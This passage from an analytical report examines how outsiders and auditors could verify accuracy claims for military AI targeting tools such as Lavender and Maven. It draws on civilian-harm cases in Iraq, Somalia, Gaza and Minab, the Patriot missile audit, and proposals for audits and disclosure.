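| Planted known cases | Yes | Suitable civilians are hard to find |
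| Sources the machine did not use | Partly | Agencies limit who may see them |
| Questioning the person | Rarely | It would warn him unless he is in custody |

A second review of 300 files would take 300 hours at an hour per file, or three days for ten analysts working ten hours a day. That is short compared with the weeks for which the Israeli army reportedly relied on the first result. Cooper's choice of a general from another command suggests that the US military can find cleared people outside the unit under review. Central Command's civilian harm team also had a separate role from the planners, and it shrank because of staff cuts, not secrecy.

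Other sources are harder to access. An agency may refuse to show an informant's reports to an outside reviewer, even when they would prove that the machine was wrong. A small team with wider access could read the sensitive material and give reviewers only its verdict on each person, though reviewers would have to trust that team. Public sources need no clearance, but searching for a single building could reveal the army's interest in it. Downloading maps and business listings for the whole country would avoid that risk.

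Software could do some of this comparison. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these functions have caught some anomalies. Judging how well they work would also require knowing how many anomalies they missed. The functions can check only records the software can reach, so they could have found the analyst's remarks about the school only if someone had connected the tool that held those remarks.

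An army can also keep the files from a spot-check and compare the reviewers' verdicts with later evidence. If captured documents or interviews with detainees show which of the 300 people were militants, staff can estimate a and r. They would have to investigate the rejected and undecided cases as thoroughly as the confirmed ones, and count separately anyone they learned nothing new about.

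## Whether outsiders can check a reported figure

If an army checked a system in secret and published only the percentage, outsiders would have to take the figure on trust, even if the check was excellent. The public has even less information about Lavender, because the 90 percent figure came from anonymous officers and the Israeli army has never confirmed that anyone did the check.

### What an outsider would need

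| What an outsider needs | What it would help to check | Why an army might keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| The system's outputs on a given date, with the threshold | Whether the sample came from the list the army used | The list names people under surveillance |
| The sampling method | The margin of error, and whether staff chose easy cases | There is little reason to |
| The criteria for a correct answer | Whether police officers counted as militants | Suspects could learn what evidence to avoid leaving |
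| The reviewers' verdicts and the files behind them | Whether another reader would agree | Files can expose informants and intercepted calls |
| A record of which strikes used which outputs | Whether the checked cases resemble the strikes | It reveals tactics, and it may not exist |

Anyone can calculate a margin of error from just the sample size and the number of confirmed names. To judge whether the check was fair, outsiders also need to know how the checkers chose the sample and what criteria they used to confirm a name. To repeat the check, they would also need the files.

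Armies have good reasons to withhold the files. A file may contain a claim about a militant that only one neighbour knew, so publishing it could get that informant killed. If fighters learned that frequently changing phones raised their scores, they would stop doing it. An enemy could use a published recall figure for tanks under trees to decide where to hide its own. Details that are harmless alone can also reveal a method when combined, so officials often refuse to release any of them. Publishing a list would also hurt the people wrongly on it by branding them as militants in front of their neighbours.

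These reasons are much weaker for some information than for others. US Africa Command withholds details of units and assets in Somalia for "continued operations security", according to *US Launches Airstrike in Somalia During Helicopter Raid Against al-Shabaab* (From the Trenches World Report, 2026). That reason is plausible for a helicopter raid. But *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 the command also stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, which it had published earlier in the same war. Likewise, an enemy gains nothing from learning whether Lavender's reviewers read 300 files or 500.

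### Strikes with no record of AI

To find out how often Maven's proposals lead to mistaken strikes, an investigator first has to know which strikes began with a Maven proposal, and the US military may not always know this itself.

On the night of February 2, 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said machine learning had helped narrow down the targets (The National, *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, 2024). BNN Bloomberg called her comments the strongest known confirmation that the US was using AI to identify targets it then hit.

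One of the strikes killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. The official account of his death developed slowly:

- In December 2024, a US report on civilian harm said the strikes had more likely than not killed two civilians.
- In January 2025, an Air Force general signed a letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family.
- In July 2025, a Pentagon report confirmed that the strike had killed a man.
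- In March 2026, Central Command answered questions about the role of AI.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a command spokesperson as saying that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

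Both statements can be true if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, went further in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), concluding that the military keeps no record that would let it trace how a target was selected. She may be right, or the spokesperson may only have lacked access to records that the targeting staff kept.

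The missile that killed al-Rawi hit a parked car a few metres from him, so his death is not evidence that Maven chose a wrong target. An investigator would need to know what analysts thought the car was and whether the software had picked it out. Central Command said it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate, but it did not release either. Outsiders had trouble establishing even whether al-Rawi was a civilian. Airwars notes in its record of the strike that most sources said he belonged to no militant group, while one listed him among a militia's "martyrs".

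Tracking AI use is technically easy. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's computer vision, said his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Staff could copy that disclosure into the strike record whenever a target came from one of those products.

Without such records, the public may learn about the software years later or not at all. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm labourer named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, says Maven's role became known only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. The US military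 rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the mistake was about who was in the vehicle, and a test of the detector would still count this case as a success because there was a vehicle on the road.

### The letters about Minab

After the strike on the school in Minab, members of Congress asked the Pentagon about AI. On March 11, 2026, 46 senators wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth calling for a full investigation and public findings (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Van Hollen Lead 40+ Dem Senators to Press DoD*, 2026). They said in the letter that the reported use of AI tools to select and prioritise targets added to their concerns (letter published by the Office of Senator Peters, 2026).

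In a more specific House letter, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow asked whether the military had used the Maven Smart System to identify the school as a target, at what point people reviewed the AI's output, and whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. NBC News reported that the lawmakers wanted answers by March 20. In a separate letter, Representative Scholten's office requested a briefing on the intelligence behind the strike and any role AI-enabled targeting played.

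Four days after the House deadline, Livingstone reported that members were still waiting for an official explanation. On March 27 every Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee signed a request for a public hearing, according to Exchange Monitor's *HASC Dems call for public hearing on Iran military campaign*. More letters followed in April. Hegseth still does not seem to have replied publicly to the questions about AI.

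In September, the press reported anonymous officials' account of overreliance on Maven, which Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises. The account gives part of an answer but leaves the House members' last question open, because reviewing a target against an outdated record is not the same as verifying it.

The senators and representatives had asked useful questions but could not compel answers. Committees can issue subpoenas, but Republicans controlled the committees in both chambers.

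### Somalia before and after Maven

An outsider who can't see a system's outputs can still look at what happened when an army began using it. On November 18, 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published such a comparison for Somalia, where, according to Manson, the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi, who wrote the study, used Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the results:

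| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that no evidence supports advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also says other changes contributed to the rise in deaths. He considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

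Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On this calculation, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and about 19 from strikes being deadlier on average.

The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. If one in seven means nine of the 64 strikes, and one in five means 31 of the 153, the share rose by about six percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about four points to a rise of about 17.

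Changed rules of engagement and other changes in military practice are a serious rival explanation, because they could have raised the number of civilian deaths without any new software. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted Obama-era restrictions, according to The Intercept (2019). Those restrictions had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more.

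The comparison is harder to interpret because the rules changed before Maven arrived. The period "before Maven" includes about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones, which also applied throughout the period after it. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) counted 34 strikes between the designation and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. That is almost four a month in both periods. If Amnesty's counts are right, the tempo jumped when the rules changed and hardly increased further during Maven's first year in Somalia. Strikes did accelerate in early 2019, with 24 in two months.

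A fairer test would compare the last nine months of 2017 with the following year, because the loose rules applied throughout. The numbers would be small, and other things may have changed, but the designation could not explain a difference. An even better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, but the Pentagon would have to disclose which strikes had used it.

The records are uncertain too. According to *Appendix A* (2023), a data supplement from a UCLA law institute, Airwars collects news reports, military statements, freedom-of-information releases and Somali social media. The supplement takes 329 likely US strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda from these records. Africa Command had claimed 245 of them, and some of the other 84 may not have been American. The Intercept reported that, of an earlier set of 61 incidents of alleged harm in Somalia, 31 had been either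 confirmed by Africa Command or rated "fair" by Airwars, a rating that requires at least two credible sources.

Official casualty figures would give outsiders a poor basis for checking an accuracy claim. Africa Command's internal documents tracked seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019, but The Intercept (2020) found that the command acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for that year. The command accepts responsibility only when the evidence makes it more likely than not that its strike caused the harm. *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* (UA.News, 2026) describes a case in which the command found the evidence insufficient but did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

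The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted statement contains no data. The Somalia figures contradict any claim that Maven visibly reduced harm there, though harm might have been worse without it. They don't establish that Maven caused deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

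### A field survey in Iraq

In *The Uncounted*, published in The New York Times Magazine in November 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal showed a better way to sample strikes. Over about 18 months they visited nearly 150 sites of airstrikes in northern Iraq, where a US-led coalition was fighting the Islamic State. For the core of the survey they chose three areas that the Islamic State had held: the centre of Qaiyara, the town of Shura, and the Aden district of east Mosul. They tried to document every airstrike in those areas and found 103.

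At each site they interviewed witnesses, survivors and local officials, looked for bomb fragments and possible Islamic State targets nearby, and compared what they found with satellite images. They then gave the coalition the coordinates and likely dates to check against its own logs.

About one in five of the coalition strikes that outside investigators identified had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate the investigators found was therefore about 31 times the official one.

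The survey is a good model because Khan and Gopal started from strikes instead of complaints. Someone who starts from reported deaths misses the strikes nobody reported and lacks the reliable count of harmless strikes needed to calculate a rate. Khan and Gopal also gathered evidence that the coalition's analysts had not used, so they could find mistakes that rereading the coalition's files would have missed.

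If chance is the only source of error, a result of one in five from 103 strikes has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 29 percent. Even 13 percent is more than 20 times the official rate. But the three areas were not chosen at random. The official rate also includes strikes on desert positions, which probably kill civilians less often than strikes on towns, so the 31-fold gap may not hold for all of Iraq. Better coalition records could have settled how much of the gap was due to the choice of areas.

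Khan and Gopal measured how often strikes killed civilians, which differs from the precision of a target list. Their rate includes a strike that hits a real Islamic State position and kills a family next door, but not one that destroys an empty warehouse mistaken for a weapons factory. They also found no discernible Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that had killed civilians. That finding comes closer to measuring mistaken identity, but it is still imperfect because fighters can leave before a reporter arrives.

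The fieldwork also ended before December 2017, when Manson says Maven reached Iraq. Anyone who repeated the fieldwork in places that the US military struck with Maven's help could use the 2017 survey as a rough baseline for targeting without Maven. They would need to compare similar kinds of area and strikes made under similar rules of engagement, and to know which strikes Maven had assisted.

### What the dead can reveal about a target list

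In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database of militants in Gaza. The database listed more than 47,000 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, it recorded about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Named fighters were therefore about 17 percent of the dead, and the outlets concluded that the other 83 percent were civilians. The army told The Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not say which ones.

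It is tempting to set the 83 percent against Lavender's claimed error rate of 10 percent and call one of them false. Both could be right. If each strike kills the person it is aimed at and a certain number of civilian bystanders, then:

Share of militants among the dead = precision of the list / (1 + bystanders killed per strike)

Very different lists can produce the same result:

| Precision of the list | Bystanders killed per strike | Militants among the dead |
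|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.3 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 17% | 0 | 17% |

In the first row, almost every name on the list is correct, and nearly all the civilians killed died because they were near a militant. In the last row, every civilian killed was on the list by mistake. To reduce civilian deaths, an army would have to change its rules on bystanders in the first case and its target list in the last. If Abraham's account is right, the army permitted enough civilian deaths to make something like the first row possible, but that doesn't prove that the list was 90 percent correct.

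The real figures are also harder to interpret than those in the table. Many people in Gaza died in shelling, in ground fighting or in strikes on buildings unrelated to a list of names. The health ministry's count left out many bodies under the rubble. The database may have missed dead fighters whom the army could not name, which would make the civilian share look too high. It may also have recorded some civilians as fighters, which would make the share look too low.

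Casualty data are therefore poor evidence about the software used in a campaign, though they are good evidence about the campaign itself. The database, for example, contradicts claims that most of the dead were militants. To test Lavender, an investigator with access could take the people the army attacked because of the list and look up how many the database recorded as fighters. But if Lavender's output had put some of those people in the database, the comparison would only be checking Lavender against itself for them, so the investigator would need to know where each entry came from.

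### Auditors and the Patriot missile

After the 1991 Gulf War, auditors with access to secret records tested the success rate claimed for Patriot missiles. President George H. W. Bush had said during the war that Patriots intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds they engaged. The Army later lowered its claim to more than 70 percent success in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent in Israel.

In 1992, the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the evidence that Patriots had destroyed Scud warheads. It found the strongest kind of support in only about 9 percent of the engagements. The Army itself had high confidence in about 25 percent. In many other cases, the records showed only that a Patriot had exploded near a Scud.

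The auditors left open the possibility that the Patriot's true success rate was higher than 9 percent, and they titled their report *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*. Their access let them separate well-supported successes from assumed ones, but they could not make up for measurements that nobody had taken during the war. Auditors of Lavender or Maven would face the same limit wherever the army had not recorded the threshold, the use of AI or the result of a strike.

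### Between secrecy and publication

An army does not have to choose between publishing its files and letting nobody see them.

| Route | What it could verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors with security clearance | The sampling, the count, and whether the files support the verdicts | They cannot force an army to fix what they find |
| Inspectors general | The same records, and whether staff followed the rules | They work inside the department they inspect |
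| Legislative committees | Officials' answers, and whether a test took place | The majority decides whom to summon |
| Publication of method and error margins | The arithmetic, the definition and the design | Readers cannot tell whether the numbers are true |

Auditors with security clearance are best placed to check an accuracy figure, because they can draw a fresh sample. They could also use sources that the first reviewers did not have, then publish the result while keeping the files secret. The main problem is that their findings may not lead to fixes. According to The Decoder, the Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in the US targeting database in 2020, six years before the Minab strike.

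Inspectors general can question staff as well as read files. But US law lets the defense secretary block their inquiries into sensitive operations or intelligence, although he must then give Congress his reasons. An inspection can also be too narrow. An inspector who checks only whether staff followed procedures could approve a target list even if half the names were wrong. Africa Command denied for a year that a strike near El Buur in Somalia in April 2018 had killed civilians, and then admitted it (Airwars, 2018). The Intercept (2023) later published the military's own investigation, which found that the strike had killed a woman and a child but that staff had followed standard procedures.

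Committees can question officials in closed session, but their members rarely have the time or training to examine a sample, so they are more useful for making disclosure compulsory. Congress requires the Pentagon to report on civilian harm, and in its August 2026 report the Pentagon accepted that two US attacks in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A similar law could require disclosure of the share of strikes that used AI and the date and result of the last accuracy test. It could also make an audit automatic. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 commentary, Brian Hudson complains that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

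Publishing the method without names would do an army very little harm. The army might report that staff drew 300 people at random from everyone above the threshold on a certain date, and that two reviewers from another unit checked them. It could then give the numbers confirmed, rejected and left undecided, and explain that "militant" meant a current member of the military wing. Readers could work out a range for the share of people correctly identified as militants, and a militant would learn nothing about how to avoid detection.

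Readers would still have to trust that the army had not swapped the list or redrawn the sample until it liked the answer. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, could help. Before the check, staff would add random characters to the list, so that nobody could test guesses about its contents, and publish the hash of the resulting file. They would then choose the sample using a public random number drawn afterwards, such as a lottery result. Changing a single name would change the hash, so a cleared auditor could later confirm that the reviewers had judged the right 300 people from the original list. The auditor would still have to read the files to find out whether the verdicts were correct.
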